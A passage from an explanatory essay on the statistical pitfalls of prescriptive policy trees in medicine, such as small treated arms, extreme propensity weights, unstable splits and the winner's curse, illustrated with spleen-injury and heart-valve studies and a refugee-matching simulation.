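| Pressure below 70, shock index below 1.551 | Embolization |
| Pressure below 70, shock index 1.551 or more, no red blood cells within an hour | Embolization |
| Pressure below 70, shock index 1.551 or more, red blood cells within an hour | Splenectomy |
| Pressure 70 or more, spleen injury of grade 4 or 5 (the most severe) | Embolization |
| Pressure 70 or more, grade 1 to 3, shock index 1.181 or more | Embolization |
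| Pressure 70 or more, grade 1 to 3, shock index below 1.181 | Observation |

Panossian and colleagues predict that following the tree would cut hospital mortality from 36.46 to 18.4 percent for patients with a pressure below 70, and from 7.60 to 4.97 percent for the other patients. They acknowledge that the recommendations for unstable patients conflict with the guidelines, and argue that the tree shows alternatives to surgery are viable.

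The predicted benefit is implausibly large. Across all the patients in the study, it would prevent about 1,600 of roughly 4,500 deaths, more than a third. But a fifth of the patients also had a serious brain injury, which treating the spleen cannot cure. Jawa, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Are interventional radiology techniques ideal for nonpenetrating splenic injury management*, analyzed 41,187 patients from the same trauma program. Death correlated only 0.02 with the severity of the spleen injury, compared with 0.31 for the overall severity of all injuries, which suggests that many of these patients died of something else. In patients without severe injuries elsewhere, predicted mortality did not differ between treatments. Confounding by indication could explain much of the apparent benefit, but the tree for patients in severe shock also has the problem of small numbers.

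### Three deaths in 21 patients

Of the 1,366 patients with a pressure below 70, doctors embolized only 88, or 6 percent, while the tree recommends embolization for 74 percent. Panossian and colleagues fitted the tree to half of the patients, so the training data contained about 44 who had an embolization.

The leaf for patients with a shock index below 1.551 held 273 training patients, of whom 21 had an embolization. Three of those 21 died, a mortality of 14 percent. This was the lowest mortality among the three treatment groups in that leaf, and Panossian and colleagues point out that it agrees with the recommendation.

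Three deaths among 21 patients give only a rough estimate of the true death rate. The estimate is 14 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 36 percent. If the true rate were 3 percent, three or more deaths would occur in a group this size only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 36 percent, three or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The interval's upper end is about the same as the observed mortality of all patients with a pressure below 70. One more death would have raised the estimate to 19 percent, and one fewer would have lowered it to 9.5 percent.

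Even this interval is too optimistic. It is calculated as if the 21 patients were a random sample of the patients in the leaf, and it isn't corrected for the algorithm having chosen embolization because its results looked good.

The other leaf that recommends embolization has weaker support. If the tree recommends the procedure to 74 percent of the 683 training patients, this leaf holds about 230 of them. Together, this leaf and the splenectomy leaf contain only about 23 patients who had an embolization. The test half of the data has the same shortage. Panossian and colleagues fitted new models to it, but those models had to use the records of roughly 44 embolized patients to estimate outcomes after embolization for about 500 patients.

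The researchers required each leaf to contain at least 20 patients, but this minimum applies to both arms combined. At an embolization rate of 6 percent, a leaf of 20 would contain one or two embolized patients on average, and about a quarter of such leaves would contain none. The tree could still recommend embolization in those leaves, based on the outcome model alone.

Panossian and colleagues compare their result with *Emergency Management of Blunt Splenic Injury in Hypotensive Patients* (2020), a registry study by Guinto, Greenberg and Ahmed. It included 1,052 patients with severe spleen injuries and a systolic pressure of 90 or less, 56 of whom had an embolization. Panossian and colleagues quote its mortality as 29.7 percent with embolization and 18 percent with splenectomy. They infer from their own model that mortality after embolization is lower than the earlier study reported.

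The two studies don't really contradict each other, because neither has enough embolized patients to estimate mortality precisely. No whole number of deaths among 56 patients gives a rate of 29.7 percent, so that figure may come from a subset or contain an error. If 17 of the 56 died, the exact interval would run from about 19 to 44 percent, which overlaps with the interval from 3 to 36 percent. After adjusting for age, consciousness and severity of injury, Guinto and colleagues found no link between embolization and mortality.

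Other hospitals have too few splenectomy patients instead. At the single center described in *Splenic Artery Embolisation for Splenic Injury in Haemodynamically Unstable Patients*, doctors embolized 126 unstable patients, of whom 4 percent died within 30 days, and took only eight straight to splenectomy. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups, but even if none of the eight had died, the 95 percent confidence interval for mortality after splenectomy would have reached 37 percent. Pooling this hospital's records with those of hospitals that usually operate would provide enough patients on both treatments, but differences between the hospitals could then be mistaken for differences between the treatments.

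A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not remove confounding. In *Severe Splenic Injuries in Patients With Multiple Trauma*, 88 of 2,537 patients died after embolization (3.5 percent) and 344 of 3,390 died after surgery (10.1 percent), a difference far too large to be due to chance. But these rates are unadjusted, and the patients who had surgery may have been sicker. In *Comparative effectiveness of angioembolization versus open surgery*, Suzuki, Shiraishi and colleagues (2024) matched similar patients in a Japanese registry and found almost equal mortality, 11.6 percent with embolization and 11.2 percent with surgery.

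### Extreme weights

Doubly robust scores do not make up for having few treated patients. In the leaf of 273 patients, the average chance of embolization was 21/273, or 0.077. If every patient had that propensity score, each embolized patient would count 13 times. Changing one outcome from survival to death would add 13 to the leaf's total under embolization, raising its estimated death rate by 13/273, or 4.8 percentage points. The simple average of the 21 embolized patients would change by the same amount. The outcome model shifts the estimate, but it does not reduce the influence of a single death.

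A single patient can have more influence when propensity scores vary within a leaf. An embolized patient with a score of 0.02 would count 50 times, and that patient's death or survival would change the leaf's estimated mortality by 18 percentage points. Statisticians measure the information lost to unequal weights with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 20 embolized patients have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 250² / 4,500, or about 14, so the 21 patients provide only about as much information as 14 equally weighted ones.

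Small propensity scores are also hard to estimate. A model trained on 44 embolized patients can't reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance of embolization from a 3 percent chance, yet a patient would get a weight of 100 in the first case and 33 in the second. When Bertsimas and colleagues introduced Optimal Prescriptive Trees, they noted as a drawback of propensity methods that such weights are unstable in small samples.

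Jawa and colleagues found that at the lowest and highest blood pressures, some of the treatments had no patients. With nobody to weight, any estimate of how those treatments would work at those blood pressures comes entirely from the outcome model, which has to extrapolate from people with less extreme blood pressure.

### What trimming gains and costs

The usual remedy is trimming, which excludes patients whose propensity score for some treatment is below a cutoff. The invented example below has 1,000 patients in shock, sorted by their recorded condition.

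| Condition | Patients | Chance of embolization | Embolized | Weight of each | Effect of one more death on estimated mortality for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 300 | 0.15 | 45 | 6.7 | 0.7 points |
| Worsening | 300 | 0.06 | 18 | 16.7 | 1.7 points |
| Collapsing | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 10 points |

Four patients largely determine the estimate. A cutoff of 0.05 excludes all 400 collapsing patients, and one death among the remaining 600 can then move the estimate by at most 2.8 points.

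But the estimate no longer covers the collapsing patients, who are the ones doctors may most want advice on. It also needs a new baseline. Suppose that under current care, 60 percent of the collapsing patients and 25 percent of the others die, so overall mortality is 39 percent. If the predicted mortality under the tree is 20 percent among the 600 others, the benefit is 5 points (25 minus 20), and comparing 20 with 39 would greatly overstate it. If doctors keep treating the 400 collapsing patients as they do now, the tree would prevent 30 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 3 points.

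Trimming also makes the policy harder to use. A doctor has to know whether the tree applies to a new patient, and that depends on a propensity model that may consist of hundreds of trees. This removes much of the appeal of a readable tree. The analyst could describe the excluded patients with a simple rule, such as a blood pressure limit, but the rule would exclude some patients unnecessarily and keep others with small propensity scores.

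Analysts who don't want to lose anyone can instead cap the weights, for example by raising every propensity score below 0.05 to 0.05. Each of the four collapsing patients then counts 20 times instead of 100. This makes the estimate steadier but more dependent on the outcome model, which has learned least about these patients. Suppose their true risk of death after embolization is 0.60, but the model, which learned mostly from more stable patients, predicts 0.30. With the correct propensity score, the four patients' outcomes would on average correct the whole error. With the cap, they correct only a fifth of it (0.01/0.05), and the estimate is 0.36. If the risk of death after surgery is 0.50 for these patients, the tree would recommend embolization, and more of them would die.

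Panossian and colleagues don't mention either trimming or capping.

### Minimums for each arm, and shallower trees

A more direct safeguard is to let a leaf recommend a treatment only if enough of its patients received it. Kallus's personalization trees have a setting for this minimum, and so does Optimal Prescriptive Trees, where Bertsimas and colleagues usually set it to 10 patients. The software package CausalML, which fits trees that estimate treatment effects, requires by default at least 50 patients in each treatment group and 100 in the leaf.

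The leaf with 21 embolized patients would meet a minimum of 10 patients who received the recommended treatment. With a minimum of 50, the tree for patients in severe shock could never have recommended embolization, because its whole training set contained only about 44 embolized patients. Even 50 patients would give an imprecise estimate of the death rate. If 7 of 50 died, also 14 percent, the exact interval would run from about 6 to 27 percent.

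With a strict minimum number of treated patients, the tree can recommend only treatments that doctors already use often, so the method won't discover that a rare treatment is better. A minimum also doesn't ensure that the treated patients resemble the others in the leaf. In a leaf of mostly collapsing patients, the 50 who had an embolization might all have been steady, and the lack of overlap wouldn't show in the count.

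Shallower trees keep more patients in each leaf. If the 44 embolized patients were spread evenly, each of the eight leaves in a tree of depth 3 would have five or six, while each side of a tree with one split would have 22. But a tree that is too shallow groups together patients who need different treatments and may recommend the wrong one to many of them. Panossian and colleagues used validation to choose a maximum depth between 3 and 8, and the resulting tree still had only three leaves.

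Noise in the scores matters as well as leaf size. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) compares trees fitted to doubly robust scores with trees fitted to each patient's estimated treatment effect. When outcomes were rare and effects varied in complex ways, the trees fitted to estimated effects came closer to the best possible treatment assignment. Estimated effects vary less than doubly robust scores because a single death does not produce an extreme value. The theoretical guarantees for doubly robust scores apply as the sample grows, and a few dozen embolized patients may be too few to benefit from them.

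### Why the splits move

A small sample makes both the tree's questions and its recommendations unstable. The algorithm compares hundreds of thresholds for each continuous characteristic, and many have almost the same total score. In the leaf of 273 patients, one changed outcome moves the total under embolization by 13 deaths. The scores of two neighboring thresholds for the shock index, or even of a threshold for age and one for blood pressure, may differ by much less than that. One patient's survival can therefore determine which question comes first in the tree. Every later split then applies to a different group of patients, so the rest of the tree can change too.

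*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2026) proves how badly this can affect causal trees, which estimate the size of the treatment effect in each leaf instead of recommending a treatment. The proof assumes favorable conditions, in which treatment is randomized and has the same effect on everyone. The tree then has no differences in effect to find, so only noise determines its splits.

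Noise makes the algorithm more likely to choose thresholds near the edge of a characteristic's range, such as one that separates the ten oldest patients from everyone else. Moving a threshold by ten patients hardly changes two groups of 500, but it can replace or double a group of ten. Thresholds near the edges therefore provide many more separate chances for a fluke, and the algorithm picks the largest one it finds. The resulting leaf has very few patients and a very unreliable estimate. Later splits cannot fix this, because they only divide the small group again.

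Cattaneo and colleagues studied the largest error anywhere in the tree. For any b between 0 and 1, the probability that this error is at least a constant times n^(−b/2), where n is the number of patients, does not shrink to zero as n grows. With b = 0.2, a thousand times as many patients only halves this bound, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall by a factor of about 32. The probability is smaller for smaller b, so the theorem doesn't imply that every large tree has a bad leaf.

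A common precaution, which statisticians call honesty, is to choose the splits with one half of the patients and estimate the effects with the other half, so that chance outcomes in the same patients don't influence both steps. But a tiny leaf also contains few patients from the second half, and the proven limit improves only by a factor of √(log log n), about 1.6 for a million patients.

The average error over all patients is small in the same setting, because few patients fall into the tiny leaves. Policy value is also an average, so a tree can have a good overall value and still give poor advice in a particular leaf.

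Simulations with 1,000 patients and two characteristics showed the same pattern. Errors were smallest for patients near the middle of the range and grew toward the edges, and deeper trees made them worse. These trees are therefore least reliable for patients with extreme measurements, such as a very low blood pressure.

The theorem concerns greedy trees without a minimum leaf size, so it does not directly cover Optimal Policy Trees, which revises earlier splits and can require at least 20 patients in a leaf. A minimum helps, but Cattaneo and colleagues argue that it would have to grow with the sample to solve the problem, and larger leaves may combine patients who respond differently. In a policy tree, if only a few patients in a large leaf received a treatment, the estimate for that treatment is also as noisy as one from a tiny leaf.

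### Experiments on stability

*Causal Tree Estimation of Heterogeneous Household Response to Time-Of-Use Electricity Pricing Schemes* (2018) reports two causal trees built from the same 1,001 real observations with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined which observations were used to choose splits and which were used to estimate effects. The two trees divided the households into different groups.

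In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), Athey and Wager fitted a policy tree with a single split to data from GAIN, a job-training program in California. The tree fitted to all the data recommended training for high-school graduates. They then fitted ten more trees, leaving out a different tenth of the participants each time. Six of these trees had the same rule, and four recommended training for people with children instead. A tree of depth 2 used both rules, each for a different group of participants.

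*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) proposes causal distillation trees, a method that aims for more stable subgroups. It first uses a flexible model to predict each person's treatment effect, then fits one tree to those predictions. Because the predictions are smoother than the outcomes themselves, the tree's splits should be less sensitive to any one person's outcome.

The method did poorly in a later test in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026), which presents a competing method. Across 50 random splits of data on HIV treatment, the first question in the distillation tree changed between the patient's baseline count of CD4 immune cells, body weight and months of earlier treatment. Another method, which fits an ordinary tree to transformed outcomes, used months of earlier treatment first in all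 50 splits. A third, Virtual Twins, used the CD4 count first in 34. Yet all the methods found a positive average effect of similar size.

A tree must be stable to be trustworthy, but stability is not enough. Two methods can each give consistent answers and still disagree about which characteristic matters most. Variables missing from the records can also consistently bias a stable tree.

There is no standard test yet for the stability of policy trees. *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness* (2020) describes a simple check: refit the tree without some of the people and count how often the new tree's recommendations match the original tree's. The paper calls formal statistical inference about a tree's stability an unsolved challenge, and *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) still describes it as an open question.

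Coordinate descent also adds variation, because its random starting trees can lead to different results on the same data. *Prescribe-then-Select* (2025) deals with this by training many Optimal Policy Trees and following the majority vote. That should make recommendations steadier, but a doctor would have to read dozens of trees to understand one recommendation.

Panossian and colleagues fixed the random seed, so anyone with the same data and program should get the same tree. This doesn't show whether another random half of the 1,366 patients would produce the same threshold of 1.551, or a tree that recommends embolization at all. They could test this by repeating the whole procedure with many seeds and reporting how often each patient's recommendation changes.

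## Why does the recommended treatment look better than it is?

In the spleen study, the algorithm recommended embolization for one leaf because only three of the 21 patients who had received it there died. The treatment may have caused that low mortality, but luck may have contributed too. An algorithm that always picks the treatment with the lowest estimated mortality tends to pick treatments whose patients were lucky, so the recommended treatment usually does worse in new patients than estimated. This effect, called the winner's curse, would occur even if doctors had assigned treatments at random and the records omitted nothing.

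The term "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006, comes from auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs. Harrison and March had described similar disappointments in a 1984 article on "postdecision surprises". The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the version that applies to policy trees in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. An analyst picks the option with the best estimated payoff in each subgroup, then averages those payoffs to value the whole tree, and the average is too high. Gelman stresses that the choices themselves may be sensible even though the estimate of their value is wrong.

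### Two equally good treatments

Suppose drugs A and B have the same true mortality. The records of one leaf give an estimate for each, *a* and *b*, and each estimate has a standard error of *s*, the typical size of its chance error. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

min(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2

The average of the two estimates is correct in the long run. The lower estimate equals that average minus half the gap, and the gap can't be negative, so the lower estimate is too low on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference *a* − *b* has a standard error of √2 × *s*, and the gap averages √2 × *s* × √(2/π), or 2*s*/√π. Half of that is *s*/√π, so the lower estimate falls on average about 0.56*s* below the truth.

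With a true mortality of 8 percent on both drugs and 20 patients in each arm, *s* is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 20), or 6.1 percentage points. The lower estimate is then on average 3.4 points too low, so the drug the tree picks appears to have a mortality of 4.6 percent. The tree would seem to cut deaths by 43 percent, even though patients in this leaf die at the same rate on either drug. The normal distribution is only an approximation for such small groups, but an exact calculation with whole numbers of deaths gives almost the same error, 3.3 points.

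| Patients in each arm | Average underestimate | Apparent cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.4 points | 43% |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 19% |
| 500 | 0.7 points | 9% |
| 2,000 | 0.3 points | 4% |

Choosing among more treatments makes the problem worse. With three equally good drugs, the lowest estimate falls on average about 0.85*s* below the truth, or 5.1 points with 20 patients per arm.

A real difference between the drugs reduces the winner's curse only if it is large compared with the chance errors, because the better drug is then chosen almost regardless of luck. If mortality is 2 points lower on one drug, the estimated mortality for the chosen drug is still about 3.3 points too low with 20 patients in each arm. With 2,000 in each arm, the error almost disappears.

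Averaging over many leaves does not remove the winner's curse, because it makes the estimate too low in every leaf, whereas ordinary chance errors fall in both directions and partly cancel. Dividing the same patients among four times as many leaves doubles the average error, because each arm shrinks to a quarter of its size. This arithmetic assumes the leaves are fixed in advance, but a real algorithm compares thousands of possible trees and keeps the one with the best total, so luck influences the boundaries of the leaves as well as the recommendations inside them.

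### A tree for replacing heart valves

In severe aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart is dangerously narrow. Doctors can replace it in open surgery (SAVR) or insert a new valve through a catheter (TAVR). *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues, 2025) uses Optimal Policy Trees to choose between the two for patients at low to intermediate surgical risk.

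The study started with 1,352 patients at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, but only 372 had computed tomography (CT) measurements of their anatomy. Matching surgical patients with similar catheter patients left 118 in each arm. Of these 236 patients, 18 died within five years, 8 after surgery and 10 after a catheter procedure.

The researchers fitted a separate outcome model to each arm, using outcome weights like those in the imatinib study, and then fitted the tree to the models' predictions. They preferred this to a single joint model partly because it produced larger differences between the two predicted risks. But separate models have separate errors, so the differences can be larger simply because they contain more noise.

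The tree's four splits use two CT measurements, the heart's pumping strength, and blood albumin. Low albumin is a sign of frailty. The table converts the paper's percentages for the five leaves into numbers of deaths.

| Leaf | Recommendation | Deaths after surgery | Deaths after catheter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery | 0 of 18 | 2 of 16 |
| 2 | Catheter | 1 of 16 | 0 of 9 |
| 3 | Catheter | 1 of 9 | 0 of 14 |
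| 4 | Surgery | 1 of 47 | 5 of 49 |
| 5 | Catheter | 5 of 28 | 3 of 30 |

Of the 118 patients who received the treatment the tree recommends, 4 died, compared with 14 of the 118 who received a different treatment. The recommended treatment had the lower observed mortality in every leaf, which Stoumpou and colleagues take as a sign that the tree agrees with real outcomes. But the models behind the tree were trained on these same patients' outcomes, so the agreement is weak evidence about new patients.

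### Rebuilding the 55 percent

Stoumpou and colleagues report that following the tree would cut five-year mortality at Hartford by 55 percent. They base this estimate on what they call a leaf analysis. Patients who received the recommended treatment keep their own outcome, and everyone else is assigned the average outcome of patients in the same leaf who did receive it.

We can repeat the calculation from the table above. In leaf 4, 96 patients at a mortality of 1 in 47 would have about 2.0 deaths. In leaf 5, 58 patients at 3 in 30 would have 5.8. The other three leaves would have none, because nobody in their prescribed arms died. The total is 7.8 deaths instead of 18, a fall of 56 percent, which is close to the published figure.

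The analysis thus predicts no deaths among the 82 patients in the first three leaves, based on 41 patients who survived. Arms without deaths are common in groups this small. If both treatments in leaf 2 had a true mortality of 7.6 percent, the cohort average, the probability of no deaths would be 0.924¹⁶, or 28 percent, among the 16 surgical patients and 0.924⁹, or 49 percent, among the 9 catheter patients. At least one arm would have no deaths about 63 percent of the time, and the leaf analysis would then predict that a tree recommending that arm's treatment prevents every death in the leaf. If the treatments truly did not differ in any of the three small leaves, all three would still have an arm without deaths about one time in five.

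The same reasoning gives a benchmark for the whole tree. If the two treatments were equally good in all five leaves, choosing the one with the lower observed death rate in each leaf would make mortality appear to fall by nearly 40 percent on average. This figure applies to leaves fixed in advance, but the researchers did not fix theirs beforehand.

Stoumpou and colleagues chose this tree from several candidates because it had the highest average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of patients who died for whom the tree recommends the treatment they didn't receive (14 of 18, or 78 percent). Specificity is the share of survivors for whom it recommends the treatment they did receive (114 of 218, or 52 percent). A tree scores higher when patients who died had received a treatment it doesn't recommend, so choosing the highest score largely means choosing the tree whose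 recommended treatments did best by chance. The researchers also considered clinical plausibility, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

If someone had chosen the tree before seeing any outcomes, a split as uneven as 4 deaths against 14 would occur by chance only about one time in 40. That calculation doesn't apply to a tree found by searching through many trees. The published 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement, from 31 to 76 percent, also fails to account for the search if it treats the chosen tree as given, as a standard bootstrap of the finished tree would. The data are compatible with a real benefit, but the 55 percent improvement is weak evidence for one.

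The observed deaths also understate five-year mortality. The cohort includes patients treated up to June 2023, but the death records end in May 2024, so anyone treated after May 2019 had less than five years of follow-up. If one treatment became more common over time, its patients had shorter follow-up on average, and the records would miss more of their deaths within five years.

### The second hospital

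Stoumpou and colleagues then applied the tree to 305 patients at St. Vincent's Hospital, also in Connecticut, and reported a 43 percent fall in mortality. An external cohort should expose the winner's curse, because chance deaths at Hartford are unrelated to chance deaths elsewhere, but this cohort could do so only to a limited extent.

St. Vincent's had no CT measurements, although two of the tree's four splits use them. The researchers filled in the missing values with a model fitted at Hartford, which gives each patient the measurements of similar Hartford patients. A patient's leaf therefore often depended on a guess about their anatomy, and the cohort can't show whether the anatomical splits work.

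Only 36 of the 305 patients had surgery, and most of the predicted benefit comes from leaf 4, where the tree recommends surgery. At St. Vincent's, 165 patients in that leaf had a catheter procedure instead, and 20 of them died. The number of deaths predicted if they had been given surgery depends on which hospital's surgical patients are used for the estimate. Hartford's rate of 1 death in 47 gives 3.5 deaths, and St. Vincent's rate of 1 in 23 gives 7.2. Over the whole cohort, mortality falls by about 44 percent if Hartford's leaf averages are used for the patients whose treatment would change, and by 34 percent if St. Vincent's are used. The published figure of 43 percent is much closer to the first result. If the researchers used Hartford's averages, the external check reused the estimates that the winner's curse had made too optimistic.

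Even the 34 percent comes mainly from one death among 23 surgical patients. It may also reflect confounding by indication, because doctors at St. Vincent's gave catheter valves to higher-risk patients and the researchers did not match the two groups.

A simpler comparison of death rates does not support the tree. At St. Vincent's, 18 of the 119 patients who received the recommended treatment died (15 percent), compared with 22 of the 186 who did not (12 percent). At Hartford the figures were 3 and 12 percent. Sensitivity and specificity fell to 55 and 38 percent at St. Vincent's, an average of 47, while coin-toss recommendations would average 50. A good external result would look different, but these figures don't prove that the tree is useless, because the leaves differ in risk. In leaf 3, for instance, 14 of 60 catheter patients died, and only two patients had surgery.

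### Smaller gains from the models

Stoumpou and colleagues also estimated the tree's benefit with their two outcome models and found much smaller gains, 20 percent at Hartford and 14 percent at St. Vincent's. In this method, called model-based evaluation, a model predicts how each patient would fare under the recommended treatment, and the analyst compares the average prediction with the model's prediction for current care.

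For the same tree and the same patients at Hartford, the leaf analysis implies about ten deaths prevented, and the models fewer than four. The models' estimate is lower because a random forest averages over many similar patients and rarely predicts that a group has no risk of death. In that respect, the 20 percent figure is more believable.

The predicted benefit comes from the same models that the tree was fitted to. If catheter valves looked good for some kind of patient because a few survived by chance, the models learned this pattern, the tree recommended those valves, and the evaluation counted the result as a benefit. The confidence interval, from 17 to 24 percent, is far too narrow for a cohort with 18 deaths, and a resampling procedure that left the fitted models unchanged would explain it. The 14 percent figure for St. Vincent's also comes from the Hartford models, so it does not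 depend on any patient outcomes there. It shows that these models predict a benefit from the tree fitted to them in a second group of patients.

### Why an accurate model is not enough

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that researchers should stop using model-based evaluation. They searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a policy and reported the gain as a main result. Of the 55 papers they confirmed by reading, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with exactly the same model used to choose it. Sixteen of the 53 were about health care.

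Many of these papers offered no justification for their predicted gains. Those that did usually cited accurate predictions (25 papers), stable results when the model was refitted to resampled data (19), or predicted probabilities that matched observed frequencies (7). Four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. Other possible defenses are that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, or that treatment was random. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which these defenses hold and the predicted gain is still false.

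Their simplest example has one treatment that varies from 0 to 1, like the dose of a drug. Suppose a health score rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at 99 percent of the maximum dose, then drops sharply to 0 at the maximum (these numbers are added for illustration). Patients received doses at random, and the analyst has unlimited data. The analyst fits a straight line through zero, and the best fit predicts a score of 99.5 times the dose.

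The line predicts scores very well because only one patient in a hundred received a dose beyond the peak. It explains 96 percent of the variation, with a typical error of about 6 points. A policy based on it would give everyone the maximum dose, for a predicted score of 99.5 and an actual score of 0.

None of the usual safeguards detects this:

- Accuracy: the average error is small because it covers the doses that patients received, and hardly any patients received the dose that the policy recommends.
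- Random assignment: no confounding exists in the example, and the error comes entirely from the shape of the model.
- Sample splitting: with unlimited data, a new line fitted to other patients is the same line, so it gives the same false prediction. For the same reason the result is perfectly stable.

The error in a model-based evaluation is the predicted outcome minus the true outcome under the *recommended* treatment, averaged over patients. An accuracy test measures errors under the treatments that patients actually received. The search for the best policy tends to assign patients treatments with favorable predictions, and some of those predictions are favorable because they are wrong.

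Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden collapse at the top dose is unusual. But they argue that real problems involve many characteristics instead of one dose, so there are more places where a simple model can be wrong without losing much accuracy.

### Rare treatments and cautious models

A more flexible model could fit the sharp drop at the top dose, but flexible models need regularization, which pulls estimates toward simpler patterns to keep the model from fitting noise. In Bastani and colleagues' second example, regularization also creates false gains, even though the model can represent the true relationship.

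In a medical example, doctors gave nearly everyone drug B and only a few patients drug A. A patient's true expected outcome is *b* times a measurement *x* on either drug, and higher outcomes are better. The model has one term for the effect of *x* and another for an extra effect of *x* in patients on B. Since almost everyone took B, the two terms are nearly identical in the records, and regularization divides the effect evenly between them.

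For patients on B, the two halves add up to the correct prediction, *bx*. For patients on A, the model uses only the first half and predicts *bx*/2. A patient with a negative *x*, who would do badly on either drug, seems to do half as badly on A. The policy therefore recommends A, the rare drug, to all such patients, and the false gain averages about 0.2*b* per patient. A second model fitted to another sample of records would divide the effect in the same way, so it would appear to confirm the gain.

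Medical records have the same structure when a treatment is rare. If a model of the rare treatment pulls its predictions toward the average, it will predict too few deaths among the sickest patients who receive it, and the treatment will appear to save more of them than it does. The balloon tree recommends a rare treatment for patients close to death. Its doubly robust scores should have corrected part of any such error, but that correction relied on few balloon patients.

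### A simulation with nothing to gain

Bastani and colleagues tested their argument on refugee resettlement. Agencies send new arrivals to different places, and researchers have proposed algorithms that match each refugee to the place with the best predicted chance of employment. Published model-based evaluations predict that this matching would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent.

The researchers simulated refugees, taking their characteristics and the 43 locations from a well-known American study. They set each person's chance of getting a job to the average of a personal component and a local component. Some people were more employable and some places had more jobs, but no person gained more than another from being in a particular place. Since every place also had a fixed number of slots for refugees, no reassignment could change overall employment.

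In each run they fitted models to 33,000 past refugees, then used those models to find the best assignment for 1,000 new ones and predict the gain. All three kinds of model predicted improvements. Boosted trees, the kind used in the original study, predicted gains of around 60 percent. Refitting the models to resampled records, a check that another refugee-matching study had used, reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large. For a regularized regression, refitting increased the predicted gain.

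The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can estimate a large benefit when none exists. It does not show how often this happens, and Bastani and colleagues say it does not prove the published matching policies ineffective. They also warn against ranking the three models by these results, because the order changed under other simulation settings.

### Fitting new models on the test half

The balloon and spleen studies estimated their trees' benefits with new models fitted to the test half of the records. Amram and colleagues did the same when they introduced Optimal Policy Trees. To set strawberry prices for a grocery chain, they split the shopping records in half, fitted the tree to one half and trained a separate model on the other. That model predicted a 77 percent increase in revenue. For diabetes, they used a random forest to estimate how the test patients would have fared on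 treatments they did not receive.

This practice is better than evaluating a tree with its own model. In the example of two identical drugs, the winner's low mortality estimate came from the luck of 20 patients, and 20 different patients won't share that luck. Their mortality on the winning drug will average 8 percent, so the predicted benefit disappears. This works only if the new patients had no role in choosing the tree. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, explains that even an evaluation method that is unbiased for one fixed policy is too optimistic about a policy chosen on the same data.

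A tree's total score on its own training patients is not a safe estimate of its benefit, even when the five-group procedure computes each patient's doubly robust score with outcome models fitted to other patients. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studied rules that treat a fixed share of people, those with the largest predicted benefit. When the rule was fitted to the evaluation data, predicting each person's outcome with a model that had not seen that person did not remove the optimism, and the estimate was even more optimistic than an ordinary doubly robust one. Fitting the rule itself on separate people reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent in eight simulated settings.

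Fitting new models on new patients removes errors that come from luck, but repeats those that come from the kind of model, the kind of regularization or a missing variable. In the dose example, this is why every half of the data gave the same line. Strawberry pricing is similar. One leaf of the tree recommends the highest price in the data, $5.00, to young, high-income homeowners without children, and the predicted revenue depends on a model's estimate of how such households respond at the edge of the price range. Amram and colleagues find the recommendation intuitive, and it may be right, but the 77 percent has not been tested in a way that could show the model to be wrong.

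Holding out half the patients for testing also leaves fewer for learning the policy. Bastani and colleagues count four separate samples in the strictest version, one for each of the two models, one for choosing the policy and one for evaluating it. If the heart-valve study's 18 deaths were split evenly, each sample would have four or five.

### The case for model-based evaluation

The main alternative to predicted outcomes is to use the actual outcomes of only those patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment, weighted to represent everyone else. In the refugee simulation, this estimate was correct on average but varied too much from run to run to be of much use. Bastani and colleagues consider this choice between a biased estimate and a noisy one typical of "medium data", where there are enough records to fit an accurate model but too few for a precise unbiased check. A model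 reduces the noise by using information from similar patients, which may justify a modest bias.

The bias may not inflate the predicted benefit, either. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, reanalyzed the American refugee data after Bastani and colleagues privately sent them the critique. Using the original study's models and assignments, model-based evaluation predicted that employment would rise by 13 percentage points from 34 percent. A doubly robust estimate gave 10 points and weighting alone gave 14. They repeated the comparison with newer data, other models and other ways of assigning refugees, and the doubly robust estimate was higher than the model-based one in seven of ten analyses.

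They suggest that regularization explains this. If a model ranks the locations correctly for each person but flattens the differences between them, it matches people well but underestimates the gain. They also fitted Bayesian models, which start from a prior, an assumption about how large effects are likely to be, and shrink extreme estimates toward it. If the prior is reasonable, choosing the best estimate no longer creates an upward bias on average.

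This is a fair reply to the claim that the published gains were an artifact, but it doesn't prove they were real. The doubly robust estimate is 10 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5 to 24, which includes a gain half as large as the model's and no gain at all. Regularization also produced a false gain in Bastani and colleagues' two-drug example and apparently a cautious estimate in the refugee data. An analyst with only the model can't tell which has happened.

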